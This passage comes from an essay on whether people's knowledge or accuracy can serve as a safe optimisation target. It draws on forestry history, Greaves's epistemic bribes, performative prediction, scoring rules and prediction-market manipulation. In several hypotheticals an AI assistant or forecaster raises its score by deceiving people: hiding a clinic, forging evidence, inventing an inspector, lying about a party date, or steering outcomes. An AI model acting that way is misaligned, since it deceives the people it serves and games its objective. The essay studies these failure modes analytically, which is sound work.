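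The first crop, which took as long as eighty years to mature, was a great success for timber. The bad effects became obvious only after foresters had planted the second. Scott quotes a forestry writer who says that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly brought "a production loss of 20 to 30 percent". With that loss, foresters would have cut only 350 to 400 cubic metres per hectare where a table based on the first crop gave 500. By Scott's account, the first crop had done so well partly because it was using up soil that the old forest had built up over a long time. Clearing dead wood and undergrowth had removed much of what replenished that soil, and pests that specialised in spruce had acres of it to feed on.

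So the foresters had understood less than their tables suggested, because they had treated the soil as constant when it was changing. An AI that simplified a town or a pond could make the same kind of mistake and keep getting an excellent score for decades before anybody noticed.

Historians and foresters dispute parts of this story. Joachim Radkau argued that officials exaggerated the wood shortage to justify taking control of woods that villagers used, but other historians think the shortage was real in many places. Centuries of grazing and cutting had already thinned the forest on much of the land that became spruce plantation, and Scott himself says that felling had badly degraded many of the old forests. He uses the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst failures of the plantations, but the word became widely known only in the early 1980s, when Germans feared that air pollution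 was killing their forests.

The losses are also open to dispute. Some foresters have blamed them on planting spruce in unsuitable places, or on villagers who removed nutrients by raking up fallen needles. In 1996, Heinrich Spiecker and colleagues reported that trees in many parts of Europe were growing faster than earlier generations had, possibly in part because polluted air was supplying them with nitrogen. The figure of 20 to 30 percent therefore seems to describe some sites, not every second planting of spruce.

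The foresters could also have chosen spruce for financial reasons, without any love of order. When they compared crops, many nineteenth-century foresters charged interest on the land and the standing trees, which favoured fast-growing trees. At 3% interest, a crop that takes forty years longer to grow has to sell for almost 3.3 times as much to be equally profitable. Scott acknowledges that the orderly forest was never fully achieved. Storms, fires and insects damaged it, and people living nearby kept grazing their animals and taking firewood.

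These disputes affect how well the forests illustrate the harm of simplifying the world, but they don't solve the problem for a knowledge target. If the soil had held up and every later crop had matched the tables, the foresters' knowledge would have been even more accurate, and they would have scored even higher on such a target for replacing the woods.

### Scoring against the world as it would have been

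A designer could try to judge people's beliefs against the world as it would have been without the AI's influence. The belief that the post office is on Mill Street would then get no credit, because the post office would have moved. Students who understood the concrete tank would get credit only for what they knew about the pond, and foresters only for what they knew about mixed woods.

This rule fails when the AI changes something for a good reason. Suppose it opens a clinic that the town would not have had otherwise. Beliefs are scored against the town without the AI, so a resident who knows about the clinic counts as wrong, and one who thinks there is no clinic counts as right. The AI would therefore raise its score by keeping the clinic secret. If a belief had to be true both in the actual town and in the town without the AI, the AI would gain nothing from secrecy, but it would also gain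 nothing from telling sick people about the clinic.

It is also hard to know what the other town would have been like. One could make a fair guess after a month, but after thirty years the town might have had different shops, mayors and schoolchildren, and somebody would have to estimate all this before scoring any beliefs. The AI would gain by estimating that the town would have turned out much as it did, and people would probably need the AI's help to make the estimate themselves.

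Some changes do help people know more. Street signs, library shelves and laboratories make the world easier to learn about, and few people would want to exclude what they learn with them from a target. The rule would need an exception for such things, and an optimiser would try to make frozen post offices and concrete ponds qualify for it.

It might be more practical to divide the work. One part of the system would make decisions about buses, buildings and forests based on other goals, such as health and convenience, and would get no credit for what people know. Another part would tell people about the results, and could change things only by informing them. Nobody would have to imagine the town without the AI, and the teaching part could not freeze or simplify the town to improve its own score. The deciding part would put up a street sign only if it had another reason to, such as helping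 ambulances find their way.

But this would prevent only the changes an AI makes to raise the knowledge score. The German foresters replaced mixed woods with spruce mainly to get more timber and revenue. A system that divided the work could make the same kind of change for the same reasons, and its teaching part would get full credit when people learned the tables.

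## The garden of imps, where one false belief buys many true ones

A system that can only inform people can still change the world, because what people believe affects what happens. It might even find that one false belief makes many other beliefs true. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described such a case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Her case is about degrees of belief, which need their own score.

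### The price of being unsure

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone fairly confident that it will rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.7, and someone certain of it has a credence of 1. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A credence of 0.7 in rain gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if it rains, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry. A credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

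Normally people can't lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while certainty has an expected penalty of 0.3. Every other credence also does worse than 0.7. But this assumes that the chance of rain doesn't depend on what anybody believes about it.

Some philosophers think accuracy, measured in roughly this way, is the basic good that beliefs can have, and they use it to explain the rules of rational belief. For example, they say that credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1 because credences that don't are less accurate than they could be.

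### Emily and the summerhouse

In Greaves's case, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a nearby summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play. Emily knows all this.

If she believes her eyes, each of the ten other children has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best option is then a credence of 0.5 in each, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she manages to be certain that the child in front of her isn't there, her penalty for that belief is 1. But all ten will then come out, and she can be certain of it, so those beliefs add no penalty and her total is 1. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

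| Credence in the visible child | Chance that each of the others comes out | Expected total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 2.485 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With n children in the summerhouse, being certain that the visible child is there gives an expected total inaccuracy of n/4, while being certain that the child is not there gives 1. The false belief therefore gives the lower expected total when n is greater than four. When n is exactly four, every credence in the visible child gives the same expected total.

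The children adjust the facts, as the helper at Temp's thermostat does, but nobody hides the arrangement from Emily, which makes the bribe harder for Hurka's account to exclude. Her denial brings the children out, and her awareness of that denial is her evidence that they will come. The evidence and the fact therefore have a common cause, and she is right about how they are connected. So she seems to gain ten pieces of knowledge by holding one false belief.

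### A leap and a promotion

Two of Greaves's other cases involve a single belief. In one, Bob is about to try to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals x, his credence that he will succeed. His expected penalty is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 and zero when he is certain either way. He therefore scores the same if he is sure he will get across and does as he would if he were sure he would fall and did.

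In the other case, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Her expected penalty is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest, at 0.25, when x is 0.5. If she is certain either way, she will be wrong, and the penalty is 1. An adviser who cared only about her accuracy would therefore keep her credence at 0.5, leaving her an even chance of promotion, while one who cared about her career would convince her that she had no hope, because she would then be certain to get it.

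### Keeping propositions separate

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that the problem lies with any theory that decides what people should believe by asking what promotes true belief. He adapts an example from Roderick Firth about a scientist who has concluded, after careful thought, that God doesn't exist. The scientist can get a grant only from a religious organisation that funds believers, and lies too badly to fool its review board. With the grant, the scientist would discover many important truths and correct many errors. Berker thinks this obviously wouldn't justify the scientist in believing in God.

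Critics say utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they sacrifice one person to benefit others. Berker says theories that add up truths similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. Counting only important truths doesn't avoid the problem, because the scientist's discoveries are important. Adding understanding or wisdom to the list of goals doesn't avoid it either, since a false belief can still lead to enough true ones to outweigh it.

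One could count only beliefs that the person holds at the same moment, which would exclude the scientist's future discoveries. Berker replies with the example of a man who pulls petals off a daisy and concludes that a woman loves him. The man is an excellent observer of his own mind, and he immediately forms ten true beliefs about that belief, ten about each of those ten, and ten about each of the resulting hundred. He now has 1,110 true beliefs that depend on the one about the woman, which is still unjustified.

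Judging methods instead of single beliefs has a similar problem. Someone who answers "not prime" for every whole number up to a million will be right about 92% of the time, but that doesn't justify their belief that 7 is not prime.

Berker's verdicts are hard to dispute, but his general ban on trading accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about others may be too strong. In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) imagine a forecaster, Bojan, who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, one credence will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so their average squared error will be 0.26. Raising both to 0.5 would reduce the average to 0.25 but make one of them less accurate. Joyce and Weatherson think Bojan should make the change, and that a ban on trades would let him refuse. Berker could answer that Bojan should make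 it because it must either rain or not, rather than for the small gain in accuracy.

Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, argues that the comparison with persons doesn't support a ban on trades. The comparison seems weak in Emily's case. A person sacrificed for others gets nothing in return, but Emily has both the false belief and the ten accurate ones, just as someone who has a tooth pulled has both the pain and the relief. If the bribe is wrong, the reason is more likely that she can see the child.

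### Socks and a pill

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein think accuracy can still be the basic good, as long as we distinguish a state of mind from the act of getting into it. They say we should judge the act by what it causes and the state of mind by how well it fits the world as it is.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She has conclusive evidence that there is a child in front of her, and she knows the other ten are coming out, so she can tell that a credence of 1 for each of the eleven children would fit the world perfectly, while her own credences incur a penalty of 1. By her own standards she is in the wrong state, so she is irrational. If she adopted the better credences, each of the other ten would again have only a 0.5 chance of coming out, but this is a fact about the act of changing her mind.

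If Emily is honest, she has no such reason to prefer other credences, even though she knows she could have been more accurate by taking the bribe. By the same test, Bob can rationally have any credence, because the chance always matches it, while Alice can rationally have only a credence of 0.5.

If Alice's boss would definitely promote her when her credence was below 0.5, and definitely not otherwise, no credence would pass the test. Konek and Levinstein accept that she would then be irrational whatever she believed, but they blame the world for this rather than their theory.

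They compare taking the bribe to choosing a birthday present badly. Someone could buy his partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. This would match the gift to her wishes more reliably than trying to work out what she wants, but a good giver chooses a gift to fit what the recipient already wants. Similarly, a rational person fits her beliefs to the world.

This explains well what is wrong with Emily's state of mind. But Konek and Levinstein also grant that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy. They point out that one could judge any act this way, including building the Large Hadron Collider or reading a sister's diary. They also accept that a belief which makes itself true is valuable once it is true, though its value comes from its accuracy and not from what it caused. An optimiser that used their account of value as its score would therefore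 have good reason to hand out the pills.

### Counting every combination

Joyce and Weatherson reply that the bribe doesn't make Emily more accurate. Greaves's sum covers eleven propositions, one for each child, but Emily's credences in those commit her to credences in many others. For example, if she is certain that there is no child in front of her, she must also be certain that this child and the first summerhouse child are not both outside. After the bribe they are both outside, so she is wrong about that too.

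There are 2^11, or 2,048, possible combinations of children outside and not outside. An honest Emily rules out the half in which the visible child is absent, and gives each of the other 1,024 a credence of 1/1,024. One of these is true, so her total penalty is

(1,023/1,024)² + 1,023 × (1/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024

or about 0.999. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false combination and gives the true one a credence of 0, for a total of 2. Her inaccuracy roughly doubles. More children wouldn't help, because the honest total always stays below 1.

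Joyce and Weatherson extend this to every proposition one can build by joining the combinations with "or", and the ratio stays the same. After the bribe, Emily is completely wrong about exactly half of these propositions, which makes her as inaccurate as anyone with consistent credences can be.

Scoring combinations makes sense for an independent reason. Suppose Ankita expects one short storm this week, with a 0.75 chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 0.25 chance that it comes on Thursday, while Bojan is certain that every day will be dry. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Ankita's penalty is 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 and Bojan's is only 1, although she was right that there would be a storm and he was wrong. If we instead score the three possibilities (a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday or no storm), her penalty is still 1.125 but his rises to 2.

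However, the result covers only bribes that make someone certain of a completely specific falsehood, and the imps also reward weaker denials. If Emily lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4, each of the other children has a 0.8 chance of coming out. Her expected penalty over the 2,048 combinations is then about 0.994, slightly lower than the 0.999 for an honest credence, so the fuller measure still favors thinking that a child in plain view is probably not there.

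Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that some bribes still work. In their example, Ankita has a credence of 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another, and both match the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition is certain to be true, and her expected penalty for the two falls from 0.34 to about 0.09. They note that this bribe seems much less outrageous than denying the existence of a child one can see.

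Their measure is also an odd choice for a welfare target. It covers 2^2048 propositions, a number with 617 digits, and almost all of them are too long for anybody to think. The woman with ten facts about her street gained nothing worth having when she joined them with "and". A designer who doesn't count such combinations as extra knowledge would need some other reason to count errors about them as extra harm.

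### A handstand

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes a yoga student in much the same position as Bob, though she has less to lose. Her teacher, who is never wrong, tells her that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. Her current credence is 0.5. If she wants to be as accurate as possible, she should become certain either that she will succeed or that she will fail, since either belief will turn out to be perfectly accurate.

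Carr thinks the student's evidence allows her to stay at 0.5. The teacher's statement favours neither success nor failure, and it would be strange if it supported complete confidence in either but nothing in between. She might also have good evidence, perhaps from watching herself, that she tends to be unsure in such situations.

Philosophers who derive the rules of rational belief from accuracy usually use a calculation that gives the answer Carr wants. They hold the student's present credences fixed and ignore the effects of changing them. She now thinks success and failure equally likely, so certainty of success appears to have an expected penalty of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for keeping her present credences. But she knows that if she were certain of success, her actual penalty would be zero. Carr concludes that this calculation can't measure how inaccurate she should expect to be.

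Carr therefore sees a dilemma. If the rules take account of what beliefs cause, they do aim at accuracy, but they can require absurd beliefs. Suppose the student will succeed only if her credence in success is 0.5 or lower. Her total penalty is lowest, at 0.25, if she has a credence of 0.5 that she will succeed and 0 that she will fail. A credence of 0.5 in each gives a penalty of 0.5. The first pair of credences is absurd because she must either succeed or fail, yet they add up to only 0.5.

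If the rules ignore what beliefs cause, they give sensible answers, but we can no longer justify them by saying that they bring people closer to the truth. Carr prefers these rules and concludes that they need a different justification, which nobody has yet supplied.

Konek and Levinstein might say that a set of credences can fit the world even if nobody holds it. That seems a fair way to compare states of mind, but it wouldn't help a designer who wants to benefit people, because Emily gets nothing from accurate credences she doesn't have. A welfare target has to depend on what people will believe and on the effects of their believing it, so its designer can't choose Carr's second option.

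### When somebody else takes the bribe

All these replies concern what a person may rationally believe, but an assistant trying to raise Emily's score has to decide what to bring about. It could show her convincing but forged evidence that the child on the grass is a projection. She would then believe, for good reasons, that no child is there, and correctly expect the other ten to come out. She would pass Konek and Levinstein's test, since nothing in her evidence would indicate that other credences fit the world better. Berker could call her belief justified without approving of the forgery, but his ban on trades concerns which beliefs are justified, not which ones an assistant may cause.

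The same thing can happen without mind-reading children. Suppose a teacher has 30 pupils and can't tell which of them will misbehave this morning. If her credence is 0.5 for each pupil, her penalty is 7.5. If an assistant falsely tells her that an inspector is in the building, she may run the lesson so strictly that every pupil behaves, and be sure that they will. Her penalty would then fall to 1, all of it from her false belief about the inspector.

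A designer could copy Berker's ban and give no credit for true beliefs that depend on a false one, but some of these trades seem good for the person. Suppose a historian wrongly thinks an archive will close in June, hurries there in May, and finds letters that change her understanding of a whole period. Most people would say she has gained far more knowledge than she lost, even if a friend knew the right date and said nothing. Whether the mistake was good for her is a separate question from whether it was rational for her to believe the date.

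Trades between people are harder to accept. Suppose ten friends expect a guest on Friday, but the party is on Saturday and he plans to come then. An assistant could make all ten right by telling him that the party is on Friday. This would be a net gain of nine under a target that adds up everyone's accurate beliefs. But the guest gets a false belief and a wasted journey, with nothing in return, so the complaint about the separateness of persons applies here in its original form.

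Heavier penalties for false beliefs would make bribes rarer but wouldn't end them. If the penalty for denying the visible child were w points instead of 1, taking the bribe would still give a higher score once there were more than 4w children in the summerhouse. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it would also make any risk of error unacceptable, so people would do best to believe nothing.

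A logarithmic penalty is a common compromise. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the credence a person had in what turned out to be true, so it is infinite for complete denial of a truth and small for cautious mistakes. Honest Emily's penalty is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.93. If she lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.1, her penalty is 2.30 for that and an expected 1.99 or so for the other ten, for a total of 4.29. She still does better by taking the bribe, though she is no longer certain of a falsehood. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, somebody can construct a case in which taking a bribe improves a person's score.

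A designer might do better to restrict the assistant's actions directly, by forbidding it to mislead anyone regardless of the effect on the score. That would rule out the forged projection, the imaginary inspector and the wrong date for the party, but it wouldn't settle what to tell Bob at the edge of the chasm. If he believes whatever the assistant says, either "You will get across" or "You will fall" would come true if he were told it, and either would give him a perfect score.

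## Forecasts and formulas that make themselves accurate

Bob's adviser can make a prediction that comes true because Bob believes it. Something similar can happen to a whole market. In the 1970s, traders in Chicago started using a formula for the prices of options, and prices moved closer to those it predicted. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that this happened partly because traders used the formula. In their view, it didn't succeed by describing a pattern that was already there.

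### Black's sheets

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, by some date. If the strike price is $100 and the share rises to $110, the option is worth $10. If the share ends below $100, the option is worth nothing. A share with larger price swings has a better chance of a large rise, so options on it are worth more. A share's volatility is the typical size of these swings, expressed as a yearly rate.

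In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. It relies on the idea that a trader can cancel out an option's risk. Suppose a call gains 50 cents when the share gains a dollar. A trader who sells two calls and buys one share then neither gains nor loses from a small move. If she kept adjusting the number of shares, she could in theory remove all the risk, so she should earn no more than the interest on a risk-free loan. Only one price for the option gives that result. That price depends on the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, and only the volatility is hard to find.

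The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie 2003) recounts that prices there at first differed from the formula's even more than prices in New York's informal market had. By the second half of the decade, the differences were too small to matter economically. One reason was that Black sold traders sheets of prices calculated from the formula. A trader could look for two options on the same share, one priced above the sheet and one below, then sell the first and buy the second. This pushed both prices towards those on the sheet.

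The formula also assumed market conditions that hardly existed in 1973, such as trading without fees and unlimited borrowing. American rules stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later let options dealers buy this way if they held roughly the number of shares the theory recommended, which made one of its assumptions more realistic. The theory also made options respectable. A lawyer for the exchange recalled that people had worried that options were a form of gambling, and that he never heard the word used about them again.

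One of the formula's assumptions, that share prices move in small random steps, did not become more realistic. If it were true, enormous sudden falls would almost never happen. But on 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. MacKenzie cites a calculation that, under this assumption, that day's fall in a related futures contract would have had a probability of 10^−160.

After the crash, option prices moved away from the formula again. According to the formula, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should reflect the same volatility, and before the crash they roughly did. Afterwards, traders charged extra for options that pay out when prices fall a long way. MacKenzie thinks the change was too large to reflect only a better estimate of the risk, and suggests it also helped protect the market against another crash.

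### Whether the formula moved the prices

A rival explanation is that options became easier to trade. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, compares the actual volatility of shares with their implied volatility, which is the volatility that makes the formula match the option's market price. For a share with an actual volatility of 30%, he estimates an implied volatility of 54% in the 1870s and 36% on a modern exchange. If we ignore interest, the formula gives a one-month option on a $100 share, with a strike price of $100, a price of $3.45 at 30% volatility, $4.14 at 36% and $6.21 at 54%. Buyers in the 1870s therefore paid about 80% more than the share's actual volatility justified, compared with about 20% more on the modern exchange.

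To find out when this changed, Mixon looked at options on McDonald's shares from 1971 to 1990. The gap between implied and actual volatility averaged 16.2% before the Chicago exchange opened and 1.2% afterwards. It shrank soon after the opening, and he saw little sign of a break at other times, such as when a calculator that could apply the formula was advertised. He concludes that the exchange was the main cause, though he accepts that traders used the theory and that prices came to fit it better.

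This evidence comes from a single company, and it may not conflict with MacKenzie's account. Mixon measured whether options in general were overpriced, while traders used Black's sheets to compare one option with another. The exchange could have lowered option prices overall right away, and traders using the sheets could have evened out the differences between options over the next few years.

Traders could also set prices fairly close to the formula's without using it. Chambers and Saleuddin (2019), in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton*, studied 135 options on copper and tin that John Maynard Keynes traded in London between 1921 and 1931. The prices differed from the formula's by 15% on average, compared with 12% in modern markets and between 32% and 50% in studies of early share options. London metal traders could easily bet on a fall in prices, which was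 difficult in early share markets, so good trading conditions may explain much of the later improvement in Chicago.

*On Performativity* (2017) goes further and argues that the theory never became self-fulfilling, since the 1987 crash proved that the financial world had never fitted it. That seems right about share prices, but the theory predicted option prices accurately for about a decade.

In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) grants that a change in prices after traders adopt a formula doesn't prove that the formula caused it. He also denies that traders could have made just any formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the correct price, buyers who trusted it would have kept losing money, other traders would have profited from the error, and people would soon have stopped using it. The real cost of cancelling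 an option's risk therefore limited which formulas could last, but many forecasts have no such limit.

### A restaurant's chances

Suppose a popular website announces the chance that a new restaurant will survive its first year. Diners avoid places they expect to close, so the announcement affects the outcome. If the website announces a chance of q, the actual chance becomes

0.5 + 0.8(q − 0.5)

If it announces 0.5, the chance is 0.5 and the forecast is exactly right. If it announces 0.7, the chance is 0.66.

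*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict, and distinguishes two goals a forecaster could have. A forecast is stable if, in the world that results from announcing it, no other forecast would fit better. The best-scoring forecast is the one with the lowest expected penalty once its own effects are counted. The two are the same when forecasts have no influence. In the paper's example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, the difference between them grows as that influence grows.

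For the restaurant, the only stable forecast is 0.5. Under the Brier penalty, the results are:

| Announced chance | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.226 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

A forecast that differs from 0.5 by d has an expected penalty of 0.25 − 0.6d², so the honest forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected penalty. A website rewarded for accuracy therefore does best by steering the outcome as far as it can. As with Bob's leap, predicting certain failure scores as well as predicting certain success.

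Steering the outcome improves the score here because the forecast influences it strongly. If we replace 0.8 with a, the penalty becomes 0.25 + (1 − 2a)d², so an honest forecast scores best when a is below one half. But even a weak influence can distort forecasts when the stable forecast isn't 0.5. If the chance is 0.6 + 0.2(q − 0.6), the stable forecast is 0.6, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.633, which makes the actual chance about 0.607.

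Whether a forecaster learns to steer outcomes depends on how its developers train it. Suppose the website announces a 0.9 chance of survival for many restaurants and 82% of them survive. If it announces 0.82 the next year, about 76% will survive, and if it keeps announcing the previous year's survival rate, its forecasts will approach 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same effect, in which methods that look for stable forecasts arrive at the worst-scoring one. A system that instead tried different announcements and kept those with the best scores would drift towards 0 or 1.

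Other forecasts make themselves less accurate, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both these and self-fulfilling forecasts. Sometimes the forecaster intends this effect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it, and distinguishes needing an accurate prediction from wanting to bring about a particular outcome.

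Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of falling ill. She will take a drug that cuts this to 10%, but only if she is told her risk is above 50%. No forecast can be accurate, because any figure up to 50% leaves her risk at 80% and any higher figure lowers it to 10%. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 50%, which leaves her untreated. She would take the drug if the forecast were 51%, and the expected penalty would rise by less than 0.01.

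### Paying for honest forecasts

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The Brier penalty is proper, but only if forecasts don't affect events. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and most later work has kept it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that without this assumption, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. The paper adds audits to the usual model and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

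Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, look for rules that reward forecasts that remain correct after being announced. They prove that for a yes-or-no event on which the forecast has limited influence, a designer can make the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as she likes.

For example, she could choose a large number k and give the website a reward of e^(kq) × (1 + k(1 − q)) if the restaurant survives and e^(kq) × (1 − kq) if it closes. The best forecast for the restaurant is then 0.5 + 4/k. If k is 100, the website announces 0.54 and the actual chance is 0.532, so the forecast is off by only 0.008.

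When k is 100, this rule's factor e^(kq) is about four million billion times as large for a forecast of 0.9 as for one of 0.54, so a few confident forecasts would outweigh all the others in a total over many restaurants. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee nearly honest forecasts when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in an election with three candidates.

They also consider forecasters that aim for stability instead of the best score, as the self-correcting website in effect does, and show that these forecasters have an incentive to be honest. But more than one forecast can be honest. Suppose a bank has a 0.9 chance of failing if the announced chance is above one half, because savers rush to withdraw their money, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are both exactly right, and both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so a rule that rewards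 honesty gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one that makes the bank less likely to fail. MacKenzie describes how something like this nearly happened in October 1987, when banks refused to lend to trading firms they feared would fail, which made failure more likely.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises a similar worry. It describes ways to make predictions that shape events and that no practical test can tell apart from the true outcomes, then asks whether such predictions are valuable. The bank's customers could not tell from the forecaster's good record for accuracy whether the forecaster had helped or ruined them.

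Conditional forecasts could help. The website could announce a restaurant's chance of surviving with few customers and its chance with many. If the announcement affects survival only by changing the number of customers, it doesn't change either chance. But the website could still gain by influencing how many customers come. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.05 with few customers and 0.8 with many. Honest forecasts then have expected penalties of about 0.05 and 0.16, so the website scores better if it drives customers away.

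Another approach would be to score only forecasts that nobody sees. The website could pick one forecast in a hundred at random, keep it secret so that it can't affect the outcome, and receive a reward based only on those secret forecasts. Scoring people's beliefs against the town as it would have been without an AI required a lot of guesswork, but here we can observe what happens to a restaurant without a public forecast. The published forecasts would be slightly wrong because they would leave out their own influence. A restaurant with a 0.7 chance without a public forecast might have a 0.66 chance once diners read that figure.

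### Five words on an earnings call

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. If a contract that pays $1 when something happens costs 30 cents, that price amounts to a forecast of a 30% chance. Some bets are about what a company's executives will say when they discuss its results with investors, so the executives can very easily determine the outcome.

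On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended such a call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people had staked $84,000 on which words would come up. DL News quotes Armstrong as saying that he had been a little distracted by tracking the prediction market. Fortune (2025) also reports the incident and a joke circulating online about market manipulation.

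The market was supposed to forecast what Armstrong would say on the call, but he read out words from it. Anyone who had bet on those words won, even if their reasons were poor. If the contract for "Web3" had cost 30 cents just before he spoke, it would have been worth a dollar a moment later, and nobody would have learned anything more about Coinbase.

In a suspected case in Paris, someone manipulated the measurement instead of the event. On 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that of anywhere else in the city. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an anonymous user of the betting site Polymarket won $21,398 by betting that the day's high would be 22 degrees, and that meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim)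 reports that there were two such spikes that month and that the French weather service filed a formal complaint about tampering. Police opened an investigation (Michigan Public, *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, 2026).

Temp's helper changed the room to match the thermometer, whereas somebody at the airport is suspected of changing the thermometer itself. If so, the bet paid out even though its prediction about the weather was probably false, and anyone who trusted the official record was misled. A better-protected sensor would prevent this, but it wouldn't help in a case like Armstrong's, because he really did say the words.

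### Knowing and being made right

Whether people know that a self-fulfilling forecast is true depends on why they believe it. On Hurka's account, they know it only if the predicted fact helps explain their evidence or shares a cause with it, and they are right about that connection.

Suppose one bettor expected Armstrong to say "Web3" because she thought he would be explaining a new product. He did say it, but because of the market, so her belief was true without being knowledge. Suppose another bettor knew that he was watching the market, and she had good evidence that he couldn't resist a joke. His character explains both her evidence and what he said, and she understood the connection, so she may well have known that he would say it. People who heard him say the words certainly knew that he had, whatever they had expected.

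The same goes for the restaurant. If the website announces a chance of 0.5 and its readers believe it, they are right. They can know the chance if they understand that the announcement affects diners and have good reason to think the website allowed for this. Readers who think the website only studied the restaurant's accounts are right without knowing the chance, because the figure depends on an influence they are unaware of.

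If the website announces 1, its readers become certain that the restaurant will survive, although the chance is actually 0.9. Their expected penalty is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for readers who correctly believe that the chance is 0.5. A target based on this penalty would therefore favour making people falsely certain over telling them a chance that they could know.

In the late 1970s, an options trader with one of Black's sheets could predict fairly well what an option would sell for the next morning. If she knew that other traders used the same sheets and would buy any option that was too cheap, she could know the price, because she had good evidence and understood why the prediction worked. But she might instead have taken the sheet's accuracy as proof that share prices really move in small random steps. She would then have misjudged the risk of a crash, even though her predictions of option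 prices stayed accurate for years.
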